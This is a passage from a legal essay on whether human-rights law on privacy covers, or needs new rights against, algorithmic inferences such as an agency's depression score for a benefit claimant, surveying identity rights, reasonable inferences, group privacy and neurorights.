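Judges ask how the person has actually appeared to others, so the right does not let people insist on a flattering self-image. For the same reason, it does little to protect matters that a person has never shown anyone. The claimant has kept her depression to herself, so under Pino's distinctions its natural protection is confidentiality.

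Italy's Constitutional Court endorsed the right in a case about a surname. Vieri Lenzi's birth record wrongly listed his mother as the wife of a man called Lenzi. When the public prosecutor in Florence asked for a correction, Lenzi stood to lose the name he had used since birth. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 13/1994* (1994) placed personal identity among the inviolable rights in Article 2 of the constitution and described it as the "right to be oneself". The judges held that the registrar should correct the false entry, but that Lenzi should be able to ask a court to let him keep the name. Correcting the record satisfied the public interest in accurate family records without renaming him.

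That reasoning is useful to the benefit claimant. The Court accepted that a statement about Lenzi was true, but did not treat its truth as settling how others would address him for the rest of his life. She might likewise concede that the score is right but dispute what the agency does to her because of it.

The right entered Italian data protection law in 1996, when the country's first general statute on the subject named personal identity alongside confidentiality. Pino discusses the label "bad payer" that a credit bureau attaches to someone, which resembles a modern risk score. He would give people weaker constitutional protection against this label than against being credited with an opinion they do not hold. He thinks the best constitutional basis for the right is freedom of expression, which includes the freedom not to express views one does not hold, whereas a credit label mainly concerns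 money. He concedes that the line may be hard to draw in practice. A fraud score would probably also get the weaker protection, although it can affect a person's life more than a misattributed opinion.

### Scholars on the freedom to become someone else

The most quoted definition in this literature comes from Philip Agre, an American scholar of computing and society. His introduction to *Technology and Privacy* (1997) defines the right to privacy as "the freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's own identity". This definition treats identity as something people work out over time, partly by showing different sides of themselves to an employer, a doctor or a sister. A leak, or a file that follows someone from one office to the next, can constrain that process. The word "unreasonable" allows for constraints that people have to accept, such as a bank insisting on knowing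 that a borrower has defaulted.

However, Agre was defining privacy, so on his account the claimant's problem is already a privacy problem. His definition supports a generous reading of Article 17 at least as well as it supports a new article.

Jill Marshall, a British human rights lawyer, reached a similar position through the European cases. In *Human Rights Law and Personal Identity* (2014) and earlier work, Marshall described how judges had turned a right to be left alone into a right to develop as a person. Marshall worries that the law also shapes the identities it protects, by recognising some and excluding others. If judges think of freedom as finding one's true self, they may end up deciding what that self is. Marshall prefers to see people as making themselves, which leaves the state less to decide.

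*A Right to Identity to Face the Internet of Things* (2008), by the Belgian lawyer Paul De Hert, argues for an explicit right to identity in response to connected objects that recognise and sort people without their noticing. Norberto Andrade, a Portuguese legal scholar, then tried to define how such a right would differ from privacy. Drawing on the Italian doctrine, he argued that someone violates a person's privacy by revealing a true fact the person keeps hidden, and violates their identity by circulating a false or distorted picture of them. Data protection law supplies procedures that serve both. For example, a hospital that leaks an accurate diagnosis injures a patient's privacy but not her identity in this sense. An agency that wrongly marks a claimant as a fraudster in a file it keeps to itself injures her identity rather than her privacy.

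Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher, objects more to treating a picture of a person as final than to the picture being false. She draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between identity as sameness, which others use to identify and classify a person, and identity as selfhood, a person's own sense of who they are. The two affect each other, because people anticipate how others see them and adjust. Someone who expects a computer system to treat missed appointments as a sign of illness may start to arrange their life around the system.

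In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), Hildebrandt argued that a person can always be computed in more than one way, so no single result fully captures who that person is. A system's designers choose its data, what it predicts and how it measures error. The housing agency trained its model on recorded fraud. Had it instead used overpayments caused by its own staff, the model might have ranked the same claimant quite differently. Under Hildebrandt's proposal, called agonistic machine learning, governments could still use machine learning, but the people a system affects should be able to contest the designers' choices and see what other models would have produced.

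### A correct score that fixes how officials act

The claimant's case shows how much these theories differ. One official might postpone her place on a training course in case she can't cope, and another might read her angry letter about a late payment as a symptom. A year later, she might have recovered while the missed appointments were still on file and the score was still 0.64.

Under the existing right, she could argue that the scoring is disproportionate. The agency would answer that it wants to offer support to people who are ill, that the model is accurate and that nobody outside the office knows about the score, and it might win. With a right to identity, she would not have to find an error or a leak, because her complaint would be that officials judge her by a description and no longer listen to her. As a remedy, she could ask that officials hear her own account before relying on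 the score, or that the score expire after a time, even if the agency may keep the underlying records.

Andrade's version of the right does not clearly help her, because a correct score does not give a false picture of her. Her lawyer could cite the Veronesi case, in which the advertiser misrepresented the doctor by using his own genuine words. The lawyer could then argue that a true fact about her health distorts who she is once officials interpret everything else about her in light of it. After she recovers, she could also rely on what Italian lawyers call the right to be forgotten. Pino describes it as a blend of confidentiality and identity, which judges developed for people whose past notoriety the media had revived.

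While she is still ill, she needs Agre's definition or Hildebrandt's, because both would let her object to an accurate description that narrows who she can be. The claim that she could object to such a description is the most original part of the view and has the least legal authority behind it. A right that stopped officials from acting on correct information could also harm her, since an official who knows that she is depressed may give her more time to reply to a letter.

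### Whether privacy already does the work

The obvious objection is that the right to privacy already protects identity, so a separate right is unnecessary. The UN Human Rights Committee defined privacy by reference to identity in 1994 and has repeated the phrase since. OHCHR has applied the same idea to inferences, and Australia accepted in G. that privacy covers identity. Lawyers in Europe have not agreed on whether a separate right exists there either, and Zaccaroni (2020), in *Fundamental Rights and Disruptive Technologies*, posed it as a question.

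This reply seems right about what Article 17 can cover. The claimant's lawyer could quote the sentence from the surname case and argue that officials who see the claimant only through a score have shrunk the sphere in which she can express who she is. The claimant would not need a new treaty, which could take decades to negotiate and which the governments with the most scoring systems might not ratify.

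But the Committee has not yet used the article in this way. In G.T.V.B. it did not decide the boy's complaint about being labelled a likely repeat offender, and the identity cases it has decided all involve an official document that somebody could correct. A separate right would force judges to deal with the harm of being labelled, which they can now leave aside whenever a familiar privacy argument is enough. A new general comment on Article 17 could do the same much more easily.

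### Whether "identity" has limits

Kurt Herndl, one of two members who dissented in the surname case, thought the Committee was "not really on safe legal ground". He pointed out that General Comment 16 defines almost every term in Article 17 but not privacy, and quoted a scholar who had called the concept "amorphous". Herndl agreed that a name belongs to a person's identity, but feared that the majority had come close to letting people change their names at whim. The other dissenter, Nisuke Ando, objected that a family name does not belong to one person alone, since relatives share it and may attach great value to it.

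Some Italian court decisions support this worry. According to Pino, judges extended the right to political parties, companies, professional bodies and even the *contrade* of Siena, the city's historic districts. In 1987 a Rome court awarded damages to a candidate for a professorship because the selection panel's remarks about his age and output might give the public a wrong impression of him. An appeal court later held that the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction. After a news report called a lawyer in legal trouble an accountant, the accountants' professional body complained that its own identity had been injured. Pino wanted a precise definition to keep the right from becoming an elusive and all-embracing "right to be oneself", a phrase the Constitutional Court had by then used with approval.

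Judges have also set limits on this protection. In 2013 the Court of Cassation rejected a claim over television footage that briefly showed a man among passengers at a railway station, in a broadcast connected with a gay pride parade. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court reasoned that he was an anonymous figure in the background, that the parade and the orientation it celebrated were lawful and carried no inherent stigma, and that anyone who enters a station accepts the risk of appearing in a crowd.

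The objection is weaker against a right not to be misrepresented, because judges can compare a description with how the person has lived. They have no comparable test for a right to remain free to change. They would have to decide when an accurate description has become too confining, and they could easily disagree. They might start with effects they can check, such as whether officials ever departed from the score after hearing the person.

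### Other people's speech

Pino observes that the most common source of injuries to identity is journalism and other forms of expression, which the constitution also protects. If people could veto portrayals they disliked, biographers and satirists would suffer. An appeal court in California refused to give the actress Olivia de Havilland such a veto when she sued over her portrayal in the television series *Feud: Bette and Joan*. According to The IPKat's *Italian court confirms that unauthorized use of Audrey Hepburn's likeness infringes* (2019), a post on an intellectual property blog, the court held that her right of publicity did not let her control her image "by censoring disagreeable portrayals".

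European judges weigh the two interests case by case. In 2011 the European Court decided that a Romanian journalist's reputation should have prevailed over a television channel's freedom of expression. That year it also held that the European Convention does not oblige newspapers to warn people before publishing stories about their private lives. Both cases appear in a Council of Europe survey of media rulings.

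The conflict is more serious when a court can stop a newspaper from publishing than when it only finds an injury and awards no damages. In 1989 a court in Pescara found that a newspaper had injured a professional man's identity by understating his income, which made him look like a tax evader. It awarded him nothing, because the newspaper had committed no crime and he could not prove a financial loss. Italian law has since developed stronger remedies. *Legal Protection of the Human Personality* (Pasquino, 2024) mentions injunctions as well as compensation where the handling of personal data injures someone's identity.

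The conflict with free speech does little to help the housing agency. A public body that scores a claimant's health in an internal file is exercising power over her, and it would struggle to present the score as an opinion it needs to be free to express. The conflict is a good reason to exempt newspapers and novelists from a new right, or to apply it to them sparingly, but a poor reason to deny the claimant a hearing before an official decides, based on a score, that she cannot manage a training course.

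## The view that new rights are needed for inferences, decisions and groups

The housing claimant can ask the agency to correct a misspelled street name, but she has much less power to make it explain why missed appointments should count as evidence of depression, or to check whether they do. Several scholars have proposed rights to fill this and related gaps. Their proposals are narrower than a right to identity because each regulates something an organisation does, such as drawing an inference, keeping a file, deciding a case or sorting people into groups.

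### Reasonable inferences

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see, correct and delete personal data about themselves. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that these rights are weaker for inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. They attribute this to the EU's Court of Justice, which has largely limited data protection law to the data that go into an analysis. Someone who disputes the conclusion has to rely on the law of the field concerned, such as benefits law. The GDPR's principles on accuracy and relevance offer little help, because they seem to cover only the input and because the organisation defines the purpose that the data must serve.

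Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right against "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify and used for an important decision. They considered requiring both conditions but thought that would set the threshold too high. One example in their 2018 summary of the proposal is susceptibility to depression, inferred from how someone uses Facebook. The right would apply even if a human made the final decision, and it would cover inferences that an organisation bought from somebody else.

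An organisation would have to justify such inferences before using them at scale. It would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision, and show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Because the requirement applies only to use at scale, the organisation could first run the trials it needs to gather this evidence. Wachter and Mittelstadt also say that organisations should not assess proportionality on their own.

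The housing agency could probably explain why it wants to predict fraud, but it would struggle to prove that its predictions are reliable, because its labels cover only the fraud that investigators recorded. The depression score fails before reliability is considered, because even a very accurate score would be irrelevant to whether somebody qualifies for housing benefit.

After the agency has drawn an inference, the claimant could challenge it as unreasonable and use the result to contest any decision that relied on it. A doctor's letter might be enough to rebut the depression score. She could not disprove a forecast of future fraud that way, so she would have to challenge the data or reasoning behind it.

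Companies are likely to object that these disclosures would expose trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that courts would have to weigh the right against intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. But an agency can explain why missed appointments matter, and how often its scores are wrong, without publishing its supplier's code. A philosophical objection, which *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses as the "Inference Principle", is that people who give up privacy over some information also give it up over whatever others infer from it. This objection has little force against a benefit claimant who gave her address and income because she needed somewhere to live.

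### A duty to substantiate

A right of this kind may already be implicit in the right to privacy. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and required any state interference with it to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect, much as the UN Human Rights Committee does. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) start from this judgment in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They add that an institution often defends a measure by claiming to know something about a person. If it can't support that claim, they argue, the benefits that depend on it should not count in the assessment of proportionality.

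They illustrate this with an employer that predicts how long job applicants will stay. The model may be accurate about past employees, but managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. The employer has now made claims about how long the applicant will stay, the applicant's character, and whether rejecting people on this basis improves recruitment. Being accurate about the first does not support the other two, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. The employer has also observed only the people it hired, so it may know little about the kinds of people it used to reject.

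More data of the same kind may not help. Let *o* stand for everything the institution records and *z* for a hidden quality such as honesty. An explanation of the records is a rule *q*(*z* | *o*) that gives the probability of each hidden quality for each record. The combined picture is then

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing this over all values of *z* gives p(o), whatever rule *q* the institution chose, so rival explanations can fit the same records equally well.

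Suppose the housing investigators have recorded fraud by 10 in every 100 claimants who move often and 5 in every 100 others. Frequent movers may cheat twice as often, and the investigators may catch every case. Or both groups may cheat at the same rate, 10 in 100, but the investigators check movers more closely, so they catch every mover who cheats and only half of the others who do. The files would look the same either way, and a million more of them would not show which explanation is true. The investigators could find out by checking a random sample from both groups with equal care, which would produce a different kind of evidence.

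Mukundan and colleagues would require the institution to set out its evidence for each claim in a document called a Validity Case. If the evidence is too thin, the institution must find more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence contradicts the claim, it must suspend use of the claim and reconsider past decisions. The person would not have to prove the score wrong, which matters when nobody can observe the quality it is meant to measure. Some systems would pass, at least for a limited use, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They have a sound basis because the disease leaves visible signs and eye specialists can supply the reference diagnoses.

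The duty extends *Puttaswamy*, which did not impose it, and an Indian judgment does not bind other states. But the argument would work under Article 17 with few changes. OHCHR already says that a state must prove that its measure has some chance of achieving its goal, and a state that relies on a score can hardly prove that without evidence that the score is sound. Against public authorities, the duty would achieve much of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want without a new right. Nobody yet knows whether it would work in practice. Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether assessors reach consistent findings and whether people obtain effective remedies.

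### Informational self-determination

Long before these proposals, the German Federal Constitutional Court had addressed the problem by protecting people's control over their data. West Germany planned a census for the spring of 1983, with compulsory questions on topics such as housing and work. After widespread protests and many constitutional complaints, the Court suspended the census that April and gave judgment on 15 December. It derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. The Court reasoned that people who do not know what others have recorded about them may avoid behaviour that could attract attention, such as joining a protest, and that this also harms democracy.

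The judges thought that no personal data are trivial once computers process them, because the importance of data depends on how someone combines and uses them. This is close to the modern worry about inference. An agency can learn little from a record of two missed appointments until it compares that record with thousands of other files.

The Court upheld most of the census but struck down provisions that let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. People who had answered for statistical purposes should not have to fear that an official would use the answers against them. The census went ahead in 1987 under a new law.

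The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised the right to informational self-determination forty years later, in a case about the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective, which represents victims of human rights abuses. Colombia's intelligence services had watched its members for years, tapping their telephones, following them and compiling files on them and their families. When members tried to see the files, the authorities did not give them effective access. On 18 October 2023 the Court found several violations, including of the right to informational self-determination, which it called an autonomous right.

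The right is "autonomous", meaning that a person can rely on the right itself. It covers much of what the UN Human Rights Committee wrote about computer files in 1988. It also lets people find out where the data came from and how long public bodies will keep them, and object to the processing. The state may restrict access for reasons such as national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary.

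It also has more force than the Committee's text, because a court applied it, and did so against an intelligence agency, where states usually claim the most secrecy. The judgment binds Colombia and guides other states in the Inter-American system.

Critics say that "self-determination" promises more control than anybody can have. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one of several values that regulators find hard to turn into risk assessments, because people disagree about what it requires. The German judges had already said that nobody has absolute control over data about themselves, since such data also describe a shared social reality, and that people must accept limits in the overriding public interest. The right is therefore less a veto over the use of personal data than a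 requirement that such use have legal authority and a definite purpose.

Read that way, it would help the housing claimant find her depression score and ask which law permits it, but it would give her little say over how the agency evaluates data it may lawfully hold.

### A human decision

Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, has argued for a right to a human decision. The drafters of the Covenant had little reason to include one in 1966, when officials and judges were always people. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) lists human decision and interaction among the issues that such a bill should address. Shany doubts that existing law can fully deal with systems that lack humanity and whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

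Two of Shany's concerns are about decisions. An AI system may make a catastrophic mistake that nobody would expect of a person, such as giving away everything somebody owns. It may also be hard to identify who is responsible for a mistake, because many companies contributed to the system, and that weakens the right to an effective remedy. Shany concludes that a state may need stronger reasons to give a task to an AI system than to give it to an official.

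The nearest existing rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. It protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide safeguards. An international right could extend this protection to people whose countries have no such law.

But human decisions are not always better. Shany himself observes that people may have good reason to demand AI systems that exceed human standards, for example in health care or to get benefits promptly. A claimant who has dealt with a prejudiced official might prefer an automated decision. This is a reason to let people choose a human decision rather than to forbid automated ones.

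The harder problem is that officials may just approve what the system recommends. Human officials postponed the claimant's training course after reading her score, so a right to a human decision would have changed nothing unless it required them to form their own view. An effective right would require a decision by an official who has the time, information and authority to depart from the score and who must give reasons. Similarly, Wachter and Mittelstadt leave out the GDPR's word "solely" because an obscure inference can harm a person however many officials handle it.

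General Comment 16 already contains much of a right to a human decision, because it requires a designated authority to decide on interferences with privacy "on a case-by-case basis". It does not say that the authority must be a person, probably because this seemed too obvious to mention. A sentence in a new general comment could make this explicit for interferences with privacy. A separate right would still be useful for decisions that do not involve privacy, though it is hard to think of a consequential decision about a person that uses no personal data.

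### Data that other people volunteer

The proposals so far give rights to the person the data describe. They work less well when the important data describe somebody else. Suppose the agency once sent a voluntary health questionnaire to its 50,000 past claimants. It compared the answers of the 2,000 who filled it in with their files.

| Pattern in the volunteer's file | Reported depression | Did not | Total | Share reporting depression |
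|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments and broken employment | 256 | 144 | 400 | 64% |
| No such pattern | 160 | 1,440 | 1,600 | 10% |

The claimant in the housing example refuses to answer any questions about her health. The agency still gives her a score of 0.64 because her file shows missed appointments and gaps in employment. Her refusal protects only her own answers, which the agency does not need to score her.

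If the 48,000 people who did not volunteer resemble those who did, the agency can flag 9,600 of them as probably depressed, about 6,144 correctly and 3,456 wrongly. If half of the volunteers withdraw their answers, the margin of error on the 64% estimate grows only from about 5 percentage points to about 7. Even if nine in ten withdraw, the margin is about 15 points, and the agency can still tell the two patterns apart. People therefore cannot avoid the prediction by withholding consent, nor can a single volunteer prevent it by withdrawing.

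The claimant here loses what Rainer Mühlhoff, a German philosopher of technology, calls predictive privacy. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) defines a violation as predicting personal information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. His example is sexual orientation on Facebook, where the minority of users who state it in their profiles provide enough data to train a model that can estimate it for everyone else.

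Anonymising the data does not help, because the housing agency could anonymise its questionnaires perfectly and still keep the 64% figure. Mühlhoff notes that the GDPR does not restrict the use of anonymised data or of the models that organisations derive from them. This problem is separate from failures of anonymisation, such as the one in the late 1990s, when Massachusetts released hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants with the names removed, and the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's record among them.

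He would let affected groups, and the community as a whole, exercise rights such as access and deletion, and would restrict what organisations may do with large anonymous data sets. These demands go further than a right to reasonable inferences. A statistic about 400 people describes those people, and applying it to the claimant is a bet on a single case. He calls this step the "prediction gap". In his view, even an accurate prediction does not make it legitimate to treat people differently.

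Mühlhoff's definition goes too far as a general rule. A hospital might use past patients' records to predict that an unconscious patient is about to develop an infection, and give that patient antibiotics early. This would meet the definition, because the hospital makes the prediction without the patient's knowledge and treats the patient differently as a result. Mühlhoff accepts that prediction has socially beneficial uses, and his main concern is abuse. But his definition would need an exception for cases like this one, and writing the exception would raise the same questions about purpose and reliability that Wachter and Mittelstadt ask.

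### Rights for groups

*Group Privacy*, a 2017 collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, examines whether groups should have privacy rights of their own. Floridi compared data collectors to fishermen trying to catch a whole shoal, though each sardine may think it is the target. Taylor had studied how researchers use mobile phone records from poorer countries to track the movements of populations. An authority that wants to stop people from crossing a border needs to know where a crowd is heading, but does not need to identify anyone in it.

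The European Court of Human Rights generally expects applicants to show that a measure affected them personally, but bulk data processing may harm everyone a little without harming any one person enough to meet that test. Van der Sloot, a Dutch legal scholar, has therefore argued for putting more weight on the duties of those who hold the data and less on individual complaints.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen reached a related conclusion in her 2021 article *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. She distinguishes the vertical relationship between a person and the organisation that collects their data from the horizontal relationships among people whom the data make comparable. Privacy law deals mainly with the vertical relationship. In the questionnaire example, the volunteers have little to complain about because they agreed to what the agency did with their answers, but the claimant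 had no say.

Viljoen therefore proposes that democratic institutions decide which uses of data are acceptable, taking into account everyone those uses affect. This could permit some collection without individual consent. For example, a public water authority might be justified in collecting household usage data to manage a drought, while a company seeking to profit from the same data would not be.

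A group right needs somebody to exercise it. Lawyers know who can speak for a church or an Indigenous nation, but nobody speaks for "people with missed appointments and broken employment", who don't know that they form a group and may have nothing else in common. The group may also change each time the agency retrains its model. Supporters of group rights could reply that regulators or civil society organisations can bring claims on these people's behalf, as consumer associations do for customers who have never met.

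International law has a partial precedent. In a 1990 case brought by Bernard Ominayak and the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous people in Canada, the UN Human Rights Committee held that it could not consider a people's claim to self-determination under its complaints procedure, but accepted that individuals who say a measure affects them in similar ways may complain together. Flagged claimants could complain this way, but only if enough of them knew about the score.

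### Brain data as a test

Whether a new technology needs a new right is a concrete question for neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity), because campaigners have already drafted the rights. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022), the Neurorights Foundation set out what it sees as gaps in existing law. The proposed "neurorights" cover mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to the technology and protection against bias.

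The UN's Special Rapporteur on privacy took up the term but built on the existing right. Brian Nougrères (2025), in *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, proposed principles for a model law that states could adapt. The principles treat data from the nervous system as highly sensitive and require free, informed, specific and revocable consent. Developers would assess the effects on human rights before starting work and take precautions against serious and irreversible harm, even if scientists were unsure it would occur. The report acknowledges that nobody can yet read people's thoughts from such data. In October 2025, JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* reported that most countries had not legislated on neurorights.

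Her definition of neurodata shows why a separate right could work badly. It covers information obtained from the nervous system through neurotechnology. Signs of depression detected by a headset would therefore count as neurodata, but depression that the housing agency infers from missed appointments would not, although the person loses just as much privacy. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) found that the technology affects human rights uniquely. But a World Economic Forum (2025) article argued for protection that does not depend on the technology, because other data can reveal equally sensitive mental states. The article's position is more convincing for privacy, where the harm depends mostly on what others learn.

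Courts have already applied existing rights to some of the hardest cases. Police in India have used a test in which a suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced it. In 2010, India's Supreme Court held that forcing people to undergo narcoanalysis, polygraphs or a related brain-wave test breached the long-standing constitutional protection against self-incrimination, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

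Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The judges relied on both the amended article and the constitution's general guarantee of private life, so it is unclear how much the amendment added.

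According to Inside BCI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report of 27 August 2026 on neurotechnology in the justice system recommends that states ban coercive uses, including lie detection, prediction and attempts to decode thoughts or memories. It also recommends that they bar evidence obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of thought. It calls for the highest standards of proof even for apparent consent, because people in custody have little real freedom to refuse. The recommendations do not bind governments.

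Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, presented the report to the General Assembly on 15 October. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that she warned of risks to dignity, privacy, freedom of thought, fair trials, liberty and protection from ill-treatment. The Covenant already protects all of these interests. Freedom of thought is particularly useful because the Covenant allows states to restrict the expression of beliefs but never thought itself. A state that forced somebody to wear a thought-decoding device could not justify this as proportionate. The UN Human Rights Council also relied on freedom of thought when it warned in resolution 58/6 (2025) that some applications might modify or manipulate thoughts.

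So brain data seem to need detailed rules more than a new right. The case for a new right is stronger where a device alters a person, because privacy law developed around what others find out about a person. Even there, freedom of thought and the prohibition of ill-treatment cover coercive uses, so a new right would mainly address the subtler effects of devices that people choose to wear.

### Whether more rights weaken the old ones

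Lawyers have worried about the multiplication of rights since well before AI. Philip Alston complained in 1984 that UN bodies were proclaiming new rights with little scrutiny, and proposed quality control. Two years later, in resolution 41/120, the General Assembly adopted guidelines for new human rights instruments. Such instruments should be consistent with existing law, concern something fundamental to human dignity, be precise enough to create practicable obligations, and attract broad international support. Where appropriate, they should also provide realistic means of enforcement.

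Calling for a new right can do harm by implying that the existing one does not apply. If campaigners say that people need a right to reasonable inferences because the law has a gap, the housing agency's lawyers can quote them to argue that Article 17 permits unreasonable ones. The agency could then score claimants freely during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. Shany recognises that many human rights advocates fear "rights inflation" and the legal and political risks of admitting gaps.

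New rights would also need supervision, and the resources for it are limited. Another treaty would need its own monitoring body or would add to the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, which is already short of money and has a backlog of complaints.

Shany answers that stretching the old rights also has drawbacks. If courts and expert bodies keep finding new duties in a sentence from 1966, they may overload it, and governments may refuse to follow their interpretations. The Netherlands made a similar argument about surnames. Shany also points to successful additions, such as the 2006 convention on disability, which spelled out what general rights require for people with disabilities, and the General Assembly's recognition of a right to a healthy environment in 2022. For AI, he recommends starting with a non-binding instrument that is more specific than general principles and less technical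 than product regulation.

The risk that a proposal for a new right will imply a gap in existing law depends a good deal on how advocates present it. The Inter-American Court called informational self-determination an autonomous right but derived it from existing articles, so it applied to Colombia's past conduct. The duty to substantiate inferences and much of the right to a human decision could be derived in the same way, through a general comment or a decision on a complaint. A state that disagreed would still have to defend itself under Article 17.

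This is harder to do for groups. The Committee's complaints procedure is open to individuals, and someone whom a model has never scored has no grounds for a complaint, even if her answers let the model make predictions about thousands of other people. Group rights also fit the 1986 guidelines least well, because nobody has defined precisely enough who would hold them. Duties on the organisations that build the models may be more practical, since a regulator could enforce them without first deciding who belongs to the group.

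## The view that the right should be read narrowly

In the surname case, the Netherlands told the UN Human Rights Committee that Article 17 did not apply and that, even if it did, refusing the new names was neither unlawful nor arbitrary. People who want a narrow right to privacy usually make one of these two claims. If the right does not cover the housing claimant's depression score, the agency owes her no explanation under Article 17. If the right covers it but such interferences are often justified, the agency must still give its reasons and could lose.

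Some philosophers make the first claim about inference in general, arguing that working something out from known facts takes nothing from anybody. The United States has long defended a different narrow reading, under which the Covenant does not protect people outside a state's territory.

### "Two and only two" conditions

In his dissent in the surname case, Kurt Herndl argued from the text of Article 17. The article prohibits interference that is arbitrary or unlawful, and he said these were the "two and only two" criteria. The Dutch officials had followed published guidelines, apparently without discriminating, so he thought it hard to call their refusal arbitrary or unlawful. In his view, the majority could find a violation only by adding a requirement that the state's grounds be reasonable, which the article does not mention. The Netherlands argued that the Committee had never found a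 lawful interference to violate Article 17 unless it also violated another article of the Covenant.

Reading "arbitrary" as "capricious" would suit the housing agency, which applies one formula, authorised by parliament, to every claimant. No official can use the score to favour a friend or punish somebody for being rude, so the formula is nearly the opposite of arbitrary in this sense. The Dutch government similarly defended its guidelines by saying that it had issued them to prevent arbitrariness.

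The drafting of the Covenant gives this argument some support. According to a 1955 United Nations commentary on the draft, some delegates thought that "arbitrary" conveyed only capriciousness and proposed adding "unreasonable", but the proposal failed. However, delegates also recalled that the General Assembly had chosen "arbitrary" for the Universal Declaration because it conveyed both illegality and unreasonableness, which would have made the extra word unnecessary. The commentary does not record how many delegates shared that understanding, but it weakens Herndl's charge that the Committee had introduced a new notion, since delegates had discussed the idea four decades earlier. The surname decision ended the pattern in the Committee's earlier cases by finding a violation of Article 17 alone.

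### A general right that nobody debated

Another historical argument concerns the word "privacy". *How the Right to Privacy Became a Human Right* (Diggelmann and Cleis, 2014) traces the drafts of the Universal Declaration, the Covenant and the European Convention. National constitutions in the 1940s protected homes and letters, but none of those the UN had collected for the drafters contained a general right to privacy.

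A general reference to privacy appeared in some drafts of the Declaration but not in others. John Humphrey, the head of the UN's human rights division, listed privacy fifth in his 1947 outline, after a person's home, family relations and reputation. The French jurist René Cassin began one version with "private life", then wrote another that protected only the privacy of the home and of correspondence. A working group restored a general reference to privacy in December 1947, and the drafting committee removed it the following May. In June 1948 the Commission on Human Rights, the body of states responsible for the text, adopted a Chinese proposal that put privacy first. The Chinese delegate said only that it was more logical to begin with the individual, followed by family and home.

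The records contain no explanation for these changes. Diggelmann and Cleis think the drafters, some working in French and others in English, probably regarded them as editorial. The drafting of the European Convention went no better. A British official argued that it did not need a privacy article because the articles on association and information already covered privacy, which they plainly did not. One draft left a blank space for an article "on privacy".

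Treaties bind states because states consent to them. A government could therefore argue that it agreed to protect homes, letters, families and reputations, but not to accept a right against statistical inferences. The 1955 commentary also gives this argument some support, because it records that some delegates doubted that a short article on privacy could work in every legal system. Supporters of the article replied that it could state a general rule and leave the exceptions to each country's legislation.

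The drafting history does not show that anybody chose a narrow right, even though nobody consciously chose a broad one. Diggelmann and Cleis conclude that the drafters failed to foresee what a general term would allow, but do not argue for confining it to what the drafters had in mind. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Drafting records serve mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity, and a record that gives no reasons can hardly do either.

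Going back to the uncontested core would not limit the right to secrecy either. Almost every draft protected the home and correspondence. As Diggelmann and Cleis point out, a home shuts out onlookers but also shelters relationships, and a letter is a way of taking part in social life. Governments also soon connected privacy with technology. About two years after the Covenant's adoption, the Japanese delegate, Mrs Ogata, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that threats to privacy were "apparent everywhere" and that technology was making new ones feasible.

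### The list that states rejected in 1960

Article 17 has no list of permitted grounds for interference because states voted against including one. On 14 November 1960, the Third Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which all member states discuss human rights, rejected a proposal by Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands to bar public authorities from interfering with privacy except under law and for specified purposes. The vote was 38 to 20, with 16 abstentions. The committee then adopted the article by 70 votes to none, with the United Kingdom, the United States and Cuba abstaining.

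The delegates' speeches make it doubtful that states rejected the list of grounds for interference in order to remain free to choose their own, as a government might infer. The Romanian delegate said that the list could justify numerous violations, and the Libyan delegate voted against it for fear that states would use it to excuse interference. The Dutch delegate, by contrast, regretted the vote because arbitrary interference would remain possible without a list, and he warned of the "omnipotence of the State". Thirty-four years later, his government cited the Covenant's drafting history to the Human Rights Committee as a reason to give states considerable freedom.

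Both sides in 1960 said they were trying to protect individuals. Some may have voted for other reasons, but the records do not support treating the result as a decision to let states interfere as they please.

### Inference as speech

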